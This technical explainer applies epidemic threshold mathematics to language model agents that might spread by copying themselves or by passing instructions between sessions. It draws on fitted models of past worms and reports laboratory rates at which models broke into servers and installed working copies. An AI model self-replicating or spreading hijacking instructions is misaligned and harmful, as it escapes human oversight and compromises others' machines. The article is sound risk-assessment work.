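# Epidemic threshold models of self-propagating language model agents

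## What is an epidemic threshold, and what kinds of agent could spread?

An epidemic threshold is the dividing line between an infection that dies out and one that can keep itself going. The number of cases grows if each case causes more than one new case, on average, before it ends, and shrinks if each causes fewer than one. Epidemiologists call this average the basic reproduction number, or R0 (read "R nought"), when it describes the early days of an outbreak, while nearly everyone can still catch the infection. The threshold is at R0 = 1.

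Kermack and McKendrick worked out the epidemic threshold for contagious human diseases in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927). Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied it to computer viruses in 1991. In 2026, several research groups applied it to language model agents. These are programs in which a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) chooses actions and carries them out with software tools.

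### Copying agents and message-borne infections

Agents could spread in two ways. A copying agent installs a working copy of itself on another machine, usually together with its weights, the very large files of numbers that make up the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind. In its experiments, a copy is the weights plus the harness (the software around the model that lets it act), running on a new host, and a finished copy can repeat the process against another target. The infected unit is a machine. A contact is an attempt on another machine, and it counts as a hop, or one new infection, only if it leaves a working copy running there. Removal happens when somebody shuts the copy down, wipes the machine or cuts it off from the network.

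Some agents don't need to carry model weights. An agent can consist of a few small text files and call a model that a company hosts elsewhere, so each copy is only kilobytes in size. The arithmetic of spread stays the same, but removal can differ. Standard models assume that infections end one by one, whereas the hosting company can close an account and stop every copy that depends on it at once.

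A message-borne infection is an instruction that spreads between agents already running, without installing a new one, by making each agent that adopts it pass it on. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines the infected unit as a session, meaning one agent's current run of work, so the same model can be infected in one session and clean in another at the same time. In the paper, a contact occurs when a session imports text or other state that another session produced. Access to a shared folder or network that could carry such state does not count as a contact. Removal includes self-correction, where the agent abandons the bad course without help, and quarantine or a reset from outside.

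*Mind Viruses* (2026) defines infection differently. In its experiments, a contact is a session in which two agents exchange text messages. The chat context resets between sessions and only an agent's files carry anything forward, so a language model judges from the changed files whether an agent was infected. Clearing the context ends an infection under Wu and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't remove one stored in an agent's files. A reproduction number for agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what its author counted as infected and as cured.

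### The SI, SIS and SIR models

Epidemic models divide a population into groups and track the flows between them. Let x be the fraction infected and s the fraction susceptible, meaning able to catch the infection. New infections arise at the rate βsx, where β (beta) is the number of others that one infected machine or agent would infect per day if all its contacts were susceptible. Multiplying by s excludes contacts with those that are not. Infections end at the rate γx, where γ (gamma) is the removal rate per day, so the average length of an infection, called the infectious lifetime L, is 1/γ days. *On the Dynamics of Deterministic Epidemic Propagation over Networks* (Mei, Mohagheghi and colleagues, 2017) reviews the three standard ways of combining these flows. In their simplest form, all three assume that any two members of the population are equally likely to meet, which is not true of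 real networks of machines and agents.

The SI model (susceptible, infected) has only the first flow. Nothing ever leaves the infected group:

dx/dt = βx(1 − x)

The right-hand side is positive whenever x lies between 0 and 1, so the infected fraction can only rise, however small β is. From a starting fraction x₀ it follows an S-shaped logistic curve,

x(t) = x₀e^(βt) / (1 − x₀ + x₀e^(βt)),

and it ends with everyone infected. The model has no threshold because it has no removal for the infection to outrun; the infectious lifetime is infinite, and so is R0. Take β = 0.3 per day and start with one machine in 10,000. Half the population is infected after about 31 days and 99% after about 46. Cut β a hundredfold and the halfway mark moves out to more than eight years, but the end state is the same. The SI model is reasonable for the first stretch of an outbreak, before anybody responds. Over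 longer spans it assumes the answer to the question of whether spread can last.

The SIS model adds removal, and sends each cleaned machine straight back to the susceptible group:

dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − γx

While x is tiny, 1 − x is close to 1 and the infection grows at the rate β − γ. Growth therefore requires β to exceed γ, which is the same as requiring R0 = β/γ to exceed 1. Written as β × L, the ratio is just infections per day times days of infection. As x rises, more and more contacts land on machines that already carry the infection, and growth slows. It stops when β(1 − x) = γ, at

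x* = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R0.

This steady fraction is the endemic level. If R0 is 1 or less, the only resting point is zero.

Suppose the infection rate is 0.3 per day and the removal rate is 0.1 per day. An infection lasts ten days on average and causes 0.3 × 10 = 3 new infections in a fully susceptible population, so R0 is 3 and the endemic level is two thirds. In a population of 10,000 machines, about 6,667 would be infected at any time. Only a third of their contacts would reach a susceptible machine, so each infected machine would cause 0.1 new infections per day, which equals the removal rate. Each day, defenders would clean about 667 machines and about 667 susceptible machines would become infected.

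For spread through messages, Wu and colleagues write the same quantity as R0 = dq, where d is the expected number of handoffs from an infected session before it ends and q is the chance that a recipient takes up the instruction. An average of six handoffs, each with a 50% chance of uptake, would again give an R0 of 3. A laboratory test of how readily a model accepts a bad instruction can at best estimate q, not d, so Wu and colleagues treat R0 as something to estimate for each deployment.

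Kephart and White modeled computer viruses with the SIS pattern. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) describe the model in *Computer Viruses*. Each day, an infected PC has some probability of an infectious contact, typically through an exchange of floppy disks (the virus's "birth rate"), and some probability of being discovered and cleaned (the virus's "death rate"), after which it rejoins the uninfected pool. They illustrate the threshold with two simulations of 100 machines. When the birth rate is five times the death rate, the number infected climbs and levels off; the endemic formula gives a plateau of 80. When the birth rate is 10% below the death rate, the virus infects a few machines and then disappears.

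The IBM group also had data from a monitored population of several hundred thousand PCs. Thousands of DOS viruses existed by 1995, but fewer than one in ten had turned up in a real incident in that population. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, attribute this partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold, even though they could copy themselves.

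The SIR model sends removed machines out of circulation for good, because somebody has patched them or switched them off. With r for the removed fraction, the flows are:

ds/dt = −βsx

dx/dt = βsx − γx

dr/dt = γx

The infected fraction grows only while βs exceeds γ, that is, while s is greater than 1/R0. Each new infection removes a susceptible machine, and no machine becomes susceptible again, so s eventually falls below 1/R0. From then on, infections end faster than they arise, and the outbreak dies out.

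Kermack and McKendrick wanted to know what stops an epidemic. One common explanation held that it runs out of susceptible people, another that the germ loses its virulence. Kermack and McKendrick showed that an epidemic can end without either, with many susceptible people left, because once their number falls below a critical density an infected person is more likely to recover or die than to infect somebody else. For an outbreak that starts small, the fraction infected at any time in its course solves

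r∞ = 1 − e^(−R0·r∞).

With R0 = 3, 94% of the population is eventually infected and 6% escape, with no more than 30% infected at the same time. With R0 = 1.1, about 18% are eventually infected. Kermack and McKendrick approximated the size of such small epidemics as twice the excess of the susceptible population over its critical size, so the outbreak leaves that population about as far below the threshold as it began above it. This rule also gives 18% for R0 = 1.1. It also implies that when a population is at its threshold, a slight rise in infectivity can cause a substantial epidemic.

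Kermack and McKendrick compared the constant-rate curve with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906 and found rough agreement. They warned that none of the assumptions strictly held and that the fit should not be used to infer the actual rates. This warning applies at least as well to curves for software agents.

Whether SIS or SIR suits a population of agents depends on what removal does. SIS fits if a machine is restored from the same backup, because it is as vulnerable as before, and SIR fits if the hole that let the copy in is closed. Resetting a session clears the context but leaves the model unchanged, so Wu and colleagues allow a reset session to become susceptible again, with no permanent immunity. The threshold is R0 = 1 in both models, because so few machines have been removed in the first days of an outbreak that whether they can be reinfected hardly affects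 its growth. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) describes how the models generally differ later in an outbreak above the threshold. SIS keeps a steady share infected, while SIR ends with nobody infected and a finite share removed.

### Why a single seed often dies out

The equations treat the infected fraction as a smooth quantity, which works for thousands of infections but not for one. A branching process models the first few infections better. It is a family tree in which each infection independently produces a random number of others.

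Put one infected machine into a large clean population, with constant rates. The next thing that happens to it is either a new infection or its own removal. Removal comes first with probability γ/(β + γ), which at the rates of the worked example is 0.1/0.4. So a quarter of all seeds infect nobody, even with an R0 of 3. In the remaining cases there are now two infected machines, each at the head of its own line, and the outbreak dies out only if both lines do. If q is the chance that a line starting from one infection eventually dies out, then

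q = γ/(β + γ) + [β/(β + γ)]·q².

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = γ/β, which is 1/R0. Above the threshold the smaller one is correct, because the chance that the line has ended by a given time starts at zero and rises only to the first solution it reaches. A single seed therefore dies out one time in three with R0 = 3, and five times in six with R0 = 1.2. Extinction is less likely with several seeds, since every one of them has to die out. With five independent seeds and an R0 of 3, the chance is 0.4%.

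Below the threshold, every chain of infections eventually ends, but some take a while. One infection causes R0 others on average, those cause R0² in total, and so on, so the expected size of an outbreak is 1/(1 − R0), including the first infection. At R0 = 0.9, the ratio in IBM's second simulation, the expected size is ten. Few outbreaks are close to that size. With constant rates, 53% of first infections spread to no other agent, and about one in fifty starts a chain of a hundred or more. Anyone who saw only one of those long chains could easily mistake it for an outbreak above the threshold. Kermack and McKendrick recognised this problem at the threshold itself, where quite a number of cases might occur. They called these cases sporadic and did not count them as a true epidemic.

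Seeds can also keep arriving. Wu and colleagues separate the rate at which sessions go wrong spontaneously from the rate at which they infect others, and only the second counts toward R0. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a seed, 10,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A fleet of agents with five seeds a day and an R0 of 0.9 would see about fifty new infections every day, indefinitely, without crossing the threshold. Preventing new seeds would end that outbreak, but not one already spreading with an R0 of 3.

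The extinction chance of 1/R0, which is 33% for an R0 of 3, assumes constant rates. If every infection lasted exactly ten days and caused new ones at a steady average pace, only 6% of seeds with the same R0 would die out. Uneven spread makes extinction more likely. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of infections passing between agents, uses the dispersion parameter k from epidemiology, where a value below 1 means that most infected agents infect few or none while a few infect many. At k = 0.2, which is within the range the paper quotes for COVID-19, a seed with the same R0 dies out about 72% of the time.

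Independence is probably the weaker assumption for agents. Copies of one model are likely to fail against the same targets, and one software update may stop all of them. Wu and colleagues list shared causes of failure, repeated contacts and finite capacity among the factors that can shift the threshold from its textbook value.

### Whether, how fast and how far

R0 determines whether spread can be sustained. It depends on the ratio of β to γ, so it has no unit of time and cannot determine how fast the agents spread, although people often read it as if it did. The early doubling time, ln 2/(β − γ), depends on the difference between the two rates. The table applies the formulas above to four pairs of rates.

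| Infection rate β, per day | Removal rate γ, per day | R0 | Early doubling time | Endemic level (SIS) | Ever infected (SIR) | Chance that one seed dies out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.5 days | 67% | 94% | 33% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 | 35 days | 67% | 94% | 33% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 days | 17% | 31% | 83% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | shrinks | 0% | about 0% | 100% |

Of the three infections that can sustain themselves, the one with β = 3 and γ = 2.5 doubles fastest but reaches the fewest machines. The one with β = 0.03 takes ten times as long as its neighbour in the top row but reaches the same number of machines, provided that defenders leave each infection alone for a hundred days. Slow copying therefore does not by itself rule out an epidemic. An agent that needs a week for each hop can have a higher R0 than one that needs an hour, if it survives long enough.

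Kermack and McKendrick's general theory supports the same point without assuming constant rates. They let infectivity vary with the age of the infection, as it would for an agent that must set itself up before it can attempt to spread. The threshold then depends on the total infectivity over the course of an infection, with each moment weighted by the chance that the infection has lasted that long. Delay lowers R0 only because the infection may be removed before a planned attempt, as when an attempt is planned for day ten and removal comes on day nine. But delay always lengthens the generation time, which is the average time from one infection to the infections it causes, so it slows any growth that occurs.

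Speed also depends on who is in contact with whom. White and colleagues found that when people share software only locally, a virus above the threshold can spread roughly linearly rather than exponentially.

The reach percentages in the table are shares of the machines or agents that could be infected. If only one machine in fifty is vulnerable, then 94% of the vulnerable machines is less than 2% of all machines. The value of β must already account for the failed attempts on the other 98%.

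Growth per cycle can easily be mistaken for the reproduction number. *AgentWorm* (2026), which models a message-borne infection among 40,000 agents, labels the curves in its figures R0, but the values are the expected number of new infections per infected agent in one cycle of interaction, as the text explains. For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model tested, that value is 2.00. The reproduction number used for the epidemic threshold also depends on how long infections last, and it is about 21 when operators find and clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. The projected endemic level is about 95%, which is consistent with an R0 of 21, whereas an R0 of 2 would give 50%.

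## What did models fitted to past computer worms show?

The best records of self-spreading software come from computer worms, programs that copy themselves between machines over a network without user action. Several research groups have fitted epidemic models to these records. The models describe early growth well, but the fits barely constrain the removal rate, and therefore R0.

### Code Red

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread among computers running Microsoft's web server software. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) used the SI model to describe its growth in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*. Their constant K is the β of the previous section, measured per hour. They assumed that every copy picked its targets at random from the whole internet and worked at the same speed, and that the number of vulnerable machines stayed fixed.

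They fitted the curve to an hourly count of connection attempts reaching the network of one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. Attempts are a better measure than distinct senders because a new copy takes a while to reach any given network by chance, so a count of senders lags behind the worm's actual spread. Moore and Shannon (2001) observed this effect in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, where the count of infected machines rose more steeply on a monitor covering one in every 256 internet addresses than on two much smaller networks.

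Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 1.8 per hour, which they considered a reasonable first approximation. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC, but growth had stopped a few hours earlier, so they concluded that it had already found nearly all the machines it would find. It restarted on 1 August, and they fitted a K of about 0.7 for that day.

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown counted a machine as infected once it had tried to contact at least two monitored addresses where no computer existed. By that definition, Code Red infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours, with about 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. Their logistic fit has a rate of K = 1.6 per hour and reaches its halfway point at 16:00 UTC. The fit by Staniford and colleagues to the same day's outbreak differs by about a tenth in the rate and reaches its halfway point at about 16:54.

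### Why a tiny hit rate was enough

For a worm that tries addresses at random, the infection rate is a product:

β = a × v × p

Here a is the number of attempts an infected machine makes per hour. The vulnerable share v is the fraction of addresses tried that could be infected, and the success rate p is the chance that an attempt on one of those addresses works. A program that makes one attempt at a time has a = 1/T, where T is the average attempt time. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, uses the same formula with p set to 1.

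Code Red picked its targets from about 4.3 billion addresses. If 359,000 of them were vulnerable, the vulnerable fraction v was about 1 in 12,000. To infect 1.8 machines an hour, a copy had to try about 21,600 addresses an hour, or six a second. The worm's design makes that rate plausible. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that each infected machine made 99 attempts at once and gave up on an unanswered one after 21 seconds, so it would try 4.7 addresses a second even if none answered.

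Moore and colleagues observed a higher rate, roughly 11 attempts a second. With 359,000 vulnerable machines and no failures, that rate would give a K of about 3.3, nearly twice the fitted value. Perhaps only half of the vulnerable machines were reachable at any moment, or half of the attempts on them failed, but the growth curve would look the same in both cases.

Almost all of the worm's attempts failed, but each failure took up only one of its 99 parallel connections for a few seconds. At the same success rate, an agent that made one attempt at a time and needed an hour for each would produce one new infection every 16 months.

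The same arithmetic gives R0, the number of attempts a copy makes in its lifetime multiplied by its hit rate. A copy of Code Red cut off after 10,000 attempts would have caused about 0.84 new infections on average, just below the threshold of 1. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) base an automatic containment strategy on a branching-process model of the early stage of a worm's spread.

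### Slammer, and two meanings of "doubling time"

The Slammer worm spread among database servers on 25 January 2003 and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that during early growth each copy made about 4,000 attempts a second and infected 7 (±1) machines a minute. It reports 74,856 infected addresses as a lower bound. If 75,000 machines were vulnerable, about 1 attempt in 57,000 would have reached one. That rate is well below Code Red's, but Slammer made attempts several hundred times as often. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that Slammer, unlike Code Red, did not have to wait for replies, so only the infected machine's bandwidth limited its speed. The logistic curve fits the early Slammer data extremely well, until the worm's own traffic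 filled the networks and growth abruptly slowed.

Both Slammer papers give Code Red a doubling time of about 37 minutes, and the first gives Slammer 8.5 seconds. Neither figure matches the infection rate it seems to come from. For Code Red, K = 1.6 per hour, so the early doubling time in the logistic model is ln 2/1.6 hours, or 26 minutes. The published 37 minutes seems to be 60/1.6, the average time one copy takes to infect one more machine. The infected population grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that time, because the new copies also infect others. The fitted curve supports the shorter figure. It rises from about 120 machines at 11:00 UTC to 180,000 at 16:00, which is ten and a half doublings at an average of 28 minutes each, even though growth was already slowing by the end.

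| Outbreak and fit | β | Doubling time, ln 2/β | Time per new infection, 1/β | Published doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Red, 19 July (Staniford and colleagues) | 1.8 per hour | 23 min | 33 min | none |
| Code Red, 19 July (Moore and colleagues) | 1.6 per hour | 26 min | 37.5 min | 37 min |
| Code Red, 1 August (Staniford and colleagues) | 0.7 per hour | 59 min | 86 min | none |
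| Slammer (Moore and colleagues) | 7 per minute | 5.9 s | 8.6 s | 8.5 s |

Slammer's infection rate and doubling time are inconsistent, and it is unclear which to correct. If each copy infected 7 machines a minute, the population doubled every 5.9 seconds, and 4,000 attempts a second imply about 125,000 vulnerable machines. If the population doubled every 8.5 seconds, each copy infected 4.9 machines a minute, which implies about 88,000 vulnerable machines. Both totals are compatible with a count of at least 75,000.

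The time per new infection is the infectious lifetime at which R0 would equal 1. To stop the spread, defenders would have had to remove the average Code Red infection in a little over half an hour, and the average Slammer infection in under nine seconds. Nobody cleaned machines that fast. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues observe that worms spread many orders of magnitude faster than the older viruses, which needed human help, while people treated infected machines at about the same pace as before. They conclude that this invalidates most of the threshold assumptions in earlier work on computer viruses. The epidemic threshold still applied, but these worms were so far above it that ordinary differences in clean-up speed hardly mattered in the first hours.

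### Countermeasures and congestion

An SI curve rises, levels off and stays level. Code Red's traffic did not stay level. On two monitored networks, the number of attempts fell from about 20:00 UTC until the worm's programmed stop at midnight. Zou and colleagues explained the fall with a "two-factor" model, in which people respond to the worm and the worm's own traffic slows it down. With s, x and r for the susceptible, infected and removed fractions, as before, the model is:

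ds/dt = −βsx − μs(x + r)

dx/dt = βsx − γx

dr/dt = γx

β = β₀(1 − x)^η

The γ terms are the same as in the SIR model. The term with μ (mu) describes owners who patch machines that the worm has not yet reached. They patch faster as the number of machines ever infected, x + r, grows and more owners hear about the worm. The last line describes how congestion slows every copy of the worm as more machines carry it, and the exponent η (eta) sets the strength of this effect.

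Zou and colleagues solved the equations with β₀ = 0.8, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06 and η = 3. In their solution, the number of active infections peaks and then declines, as the number of machines sending Code Red traffic did. By 19:00 UTC, the worm in the model has infected only about 60% of the vulnerable machines online, whereas Staniford and colleagues had judged Code Red close to saturation at about that time.

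These values imply an R0 of 0.8/0.05 = 16 at the start of the outbreak. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the parameters to make the solution match the data, so this is not a measurement of Code Red's R0. The congestion term is also a strong assumption. With η = 3, each copy spreads at about a third of its original rate once 30% of machines carry the worm. Zou and colleagues had reports of routers that restarted or ran out of memory under the load, but no measurement of how much a typical copy slowed down.

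The evidence for removal is better, though ambiguous. Zou and colleagues point to monitoring data showing that more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had stopped sending worm traffic before midnight. But Moore and colleagues, who collected those data, report that most machines stopped in the last hour before midnight, and they attribute the large rise in inactive machines to the worm's programmed stop. A computer whose clock ran fast would have stopped early without anyone cleaning it.

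People switching off their computers at the end of the workday could also explain part of the decline. In the August data, Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the afternoon and evening, apparently because many were desktop computers that were turned off when their users went home. About 44% of the machines infected on 19 July were in the United States, and 20:00 UTC is 4 p.m. on the US east coast.

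Zou and colleagues are right that a logistic curve fitted to the first hours will overestimate how far a worm spreads if people respond or networks clog. For a fast worm, the correction is small. Even in their model, Code Red reached more than half of its targets within about nine hours.

### Mirai and its steady state

Mirai lasted long enough for the removal of infections to affect its spread. It infected home routers, cameras and video recorders from August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked it for seven months using a monitor that covered 4.7 million IP addresses. Restarting a device cleared the infection but left the device as vulnerable as before, as in the SIS model. The number of infected devices levelled off for a time at 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016, as that model predicts.

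The number of infected devices later jumped to a peak of 600,000 at the end of November, after a variant of Mirai began to infect devices with a different weakness, and had dropped to about 100,000 by late February 2017. In the SIS model, the endemic level shifts when the infection rate, the removal rate or the number of vulnerable devices changes. For Mirai, at least the number of vulnerable devices had changed in November. Later, removals seem to have come in large batches. Infections on the network of one operator, Telefónica Colombia, fell by 98.5%, or 38,589 devices. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some operators acted against the worm. A constant removal rate γ describes such a decline poorly.

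Mirai's early growth is also hard to summarise in one number. Antonakakis and colleagues give a doubling time of 75 minutes (76 in a figure caption) and say Mirai was slower than Code Red, for which they repeat the 37-minute figure. They also report that 834 devices began searching for targets in the first minute, and that Mirai had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Those counts imply a doubling about every two and a half minutes at first and about every eight hours afterwards. Doubling every 75 minutes from 11,000 devices would have produced more than 600 million within the 20 hours, so the 75-minute figure can describe only part of the growth.

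One possible reason is that Mirai devices reported targets to a central server instead of installing new copies themselves. A separate program did the installing, and Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that it may have been a bottleneck. If it was, new infections depended more on the capacity of a few servers than on the number of infected devices, and the SI equation did not apply.

Infections are also hard to count over weeks or months, because internet providers regularly give machines new addresses, so one machine can be counted several times. Over seven months, 55.4 million addresses sent Mirai traffic, but no more than about 600,000 devices were infected at once. Code Red monitors likewise recorded two million active addresses between 2 and 16 August 2001, but only 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes. Several infected machines can also share one public address, which makes the count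 too low. Moore and colleagues trust address counts for up to about 24 hours, so the figure of 359,000 for 19 July is more reliable than any of the later totals.

### What a growth curve leaves open

Fitting a model to a worm's early growth gives the product a × v × p but not the individual values, which can mislead, as Code Red's second outbreak shows. The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues attributed the drop in K from 1.8 to 0.7 to a fall in the number of vulnerable systems, to a little under 40% of the July figure. Direct checks suggest a smaller fall. When Moore and colleagues tested random samples of the machines infected in July, only about 32% had been patched before the worm returned. On 1 August they counted about 275,000 infected addresses, 77% of the July total. If the July outbreak had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines, as Staniford and colleagues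 believed, then most of those machines were still vulnerable in August, and something else must have slowed the worm. One possible cause is that some internet providers had temporarily blocked the kind of traffic it used.

Early growth constrains removal even less, because it depends on the difference β − γ. The Code Red curve grew at 1.8 per hour, which fits β = 1.8 with no removal (R0 is infinite), β = 1.9 with γ = 0.1 (R0 = 19), or β = 3.6 with γ = 1.8 (R0 = 2). In all three cases, the infected population doubles every 23 minutes until it begins to run out of targets. Monitoring data rule out the third case for Code Red, even though its β is close to the 3.3 suggested by 11 attempts a second. It implies that infections lasted 33 minutes on average, but more than half of the infected machines were still active late in the day. Distinguishing these cases requires data on when each infected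 machine became active and when it stopped.

In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022), Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues studied WannaCry, a worm that first spread in 2017. They collected 15 traces of it by running vulnerable copies of Windows in a virtual environment. The time between infection attempts by the same machine varied much more than a constant rate would produce, so they extended the SIR model with a dormant state, in which an infected machine pauses and later resumes. The new model fitted better than SI, SIS or SIR on a score that penalises extra parameters.

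In that model's equations, a dormant machine always wakes up, and machines recover only while active. Pauses therefore slow growth but don't change the total active time of an infection, so R0 is still the infection rate divided by the recovery rate, and the threshold stays the same. The estimated recovery rate remains uncertain, because Chernikova and colleagues inferred recovery from machines that stayed silent until the end of the recording, and a machine in a very long pause would look the same. They also assumed that no machine was immune at the start, so their fits don't estimate what share of machines on a real network is vulnerable.

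Every worm discussed here spread widely, but Zou and colleagues note that new viruses and worms appear almost every day and few of them do. Infection curves exist only for those few. The curves can show how fast software spreads when it is far above the threshold, but not how often new software exceeds it. Near the threshold, where most initial infections die out, an outbreak that survives probably grew faster than average at the start, so an R0 estimated from its first few infections would tend to be too high.

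Two sets of simulations gave different results for how much chance affects the spread of a fast worm. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, and no more than 80% in 95 of the outbreaks. Zou and colleagues also ran their model 100 times, but their highest and lowest infection curves were never more than 0.23% of the population apart. The difference probably comes from the set-up. Zou and colleagues started with ten infected machines and, at least while infections were rare, had each copy find its next target after a fixed delay, which removes most of the early randomness. In Moore and colleagues' simulations, each attempt succeeded or failed at random, which is closer to how a real outbreak begins.

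### Worms that AI helps people write

AI could contribute to an outbreak by helping a person write a conventional worm, which then spreads with no model involved, or by spreading itself, as a copying agent does. Halstead and Righetti (2026) study the first possibility in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They consider worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, another worm from 2017.

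The growth curves of Code Red and Slammer are a reasonable guide to how a worm written by a language model would spread, because the finished program would make attempts at machine speed, using little computation for each, whoever or whatever wrote it. They are a poor guide to an agent that copies itself, because if a language model has to work through every attempt, the attempt rate a is far smaller, and v and p depend on the model's skill against each target instead of on a single weakness fixed in advance.

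Halstead and Righetti model the expected damage from destructive worms rather than estimating a reproduction number. They break that damage into how many people or states could build such a worm, how many of those would release it, and how much harm it would do. They identify the main bottleneck as developing "elite exploits", their term for ways of breaking into widely used software that need no action by a user and give extensive control of the machine. As historical evidence, they cite the April 2017 leak of such tools, which the US National Security Agency had developed. WannaCry and NotPetya both used them within two months. Willingness to release worms seems to have been less scarce, since individual hackers regularly did so between 1998 and 2005, before better security made it much harder.

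A survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute from July 2025 to January 2026 supplied numbers for the model. Its respondents, 17 to 21 in each wave, were cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. They compared a baseline without further AI progress with a scenario in which access to frontier AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, the AI models in this scenario had no safeguards and anyone could download them.

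Halstead and Righetti put the damage from WannaCry at about $1 billion and from NotPetya at about $10 billion, and think worst-case versions of either could have cost around $100 billion. An accidental off switch halted WannaCry after seven hours. In their risk model, the AI scenario adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When respondents estimated the risk directly, the scenario roughly tripled the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026. The median estimate of total expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The model's dollar figures differ from the respondents' partly because the model covers only the first major worm.

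These estimates are useful as orders of magnitude, which is how Halstead and Righetti present them. Each wave had at most 21 people split between two groups, so the smaller group had no more than ten. Respondents had also read an interim version of the report before answering, which makes their broad agreement with it on the size of the risk weaker support. They disagreed a good deal about the inputs, especially how willing states would be to release such a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

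The median respondent in each group thought unrestricted release would be riskier than if companies kept the models on their own servers with safeguards or gave defenders a four-month head start. Respondents disagreed widely about how much either measure would help, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

The scenario is closer now than it was when the forecasters answered the survey. At that time, frontier models were good at finding weaknesses in software but poor at turning them into working exploits. That changed in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both dates now look conservative.

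## How often does a copying agent succeed, and how long does each copy take?

A copying agent can fail in many more ways than a conventional worm, which repeats the same few steps against every target. The agent has to work out how to get into each machine and then get a large model running on unfamiliar hardware. Measurements of how often it fails are recent, and all come from laboratory experiments in which the experimenters made every target vulnerable. These measurements can therefore be used to estimate the success rate p and, less reliably, the attempt time T, but not the vulnerable share v, which the experimenters in effect set to 1.

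### Copying with access already granted

In the earliest of these experiments, the agents didn't have to break in. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai gave them access to the destination and told them to copy themselves there. Two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 50% and 90% of trials. In 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves in this way. Air and colleagues cite a success rate of 70% for one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

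*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the group's first study, argues that the system did not technically meet the threshold for autonomous replication used by METR, which evaluates AI models. It accepts that the agents could copy their weights and software to another file system and adjust to errors. In an epidemic model, these percentages cover only the last stage of a hop.

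The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured the stages separately in RepliBench (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025). Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up on a new computer and staying there. The researchers concluded that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded on many components and were improving rapidly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but that score counts a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeds. A model that succeeds on 7% of tries would pass about half the time, so a high score is compatible with a low p.

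### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. In each run, an agent started on one machine with a vulnerable server next to it. The agent had to take control of the server and run a model there, along with the software that lets the model act. The run counted as a success once the new copy answered requests. The table shows the results for the first target.

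| Model in control | Model it installed | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, refusals counted as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
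| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |

The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and about 65% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. Claude's 81% is therefore its success rate at installing Qwen, and only the Qwen rows describe an agent copying itself. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its attempts. An epidemic model would use 81% for hops that Claude makes and 19% for hops that its Qwen copies make.

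Whether to exclude refusals depends on the scenario. Excluding them makes sense if somebody releases an open-weight model on purpose, because fine-tuning can remove its safety training. For a model in its published form, refusals count as failures because a copy that refuses doesn't spread, and the success rate for Qwen3.5-122B is then closer to 7%.

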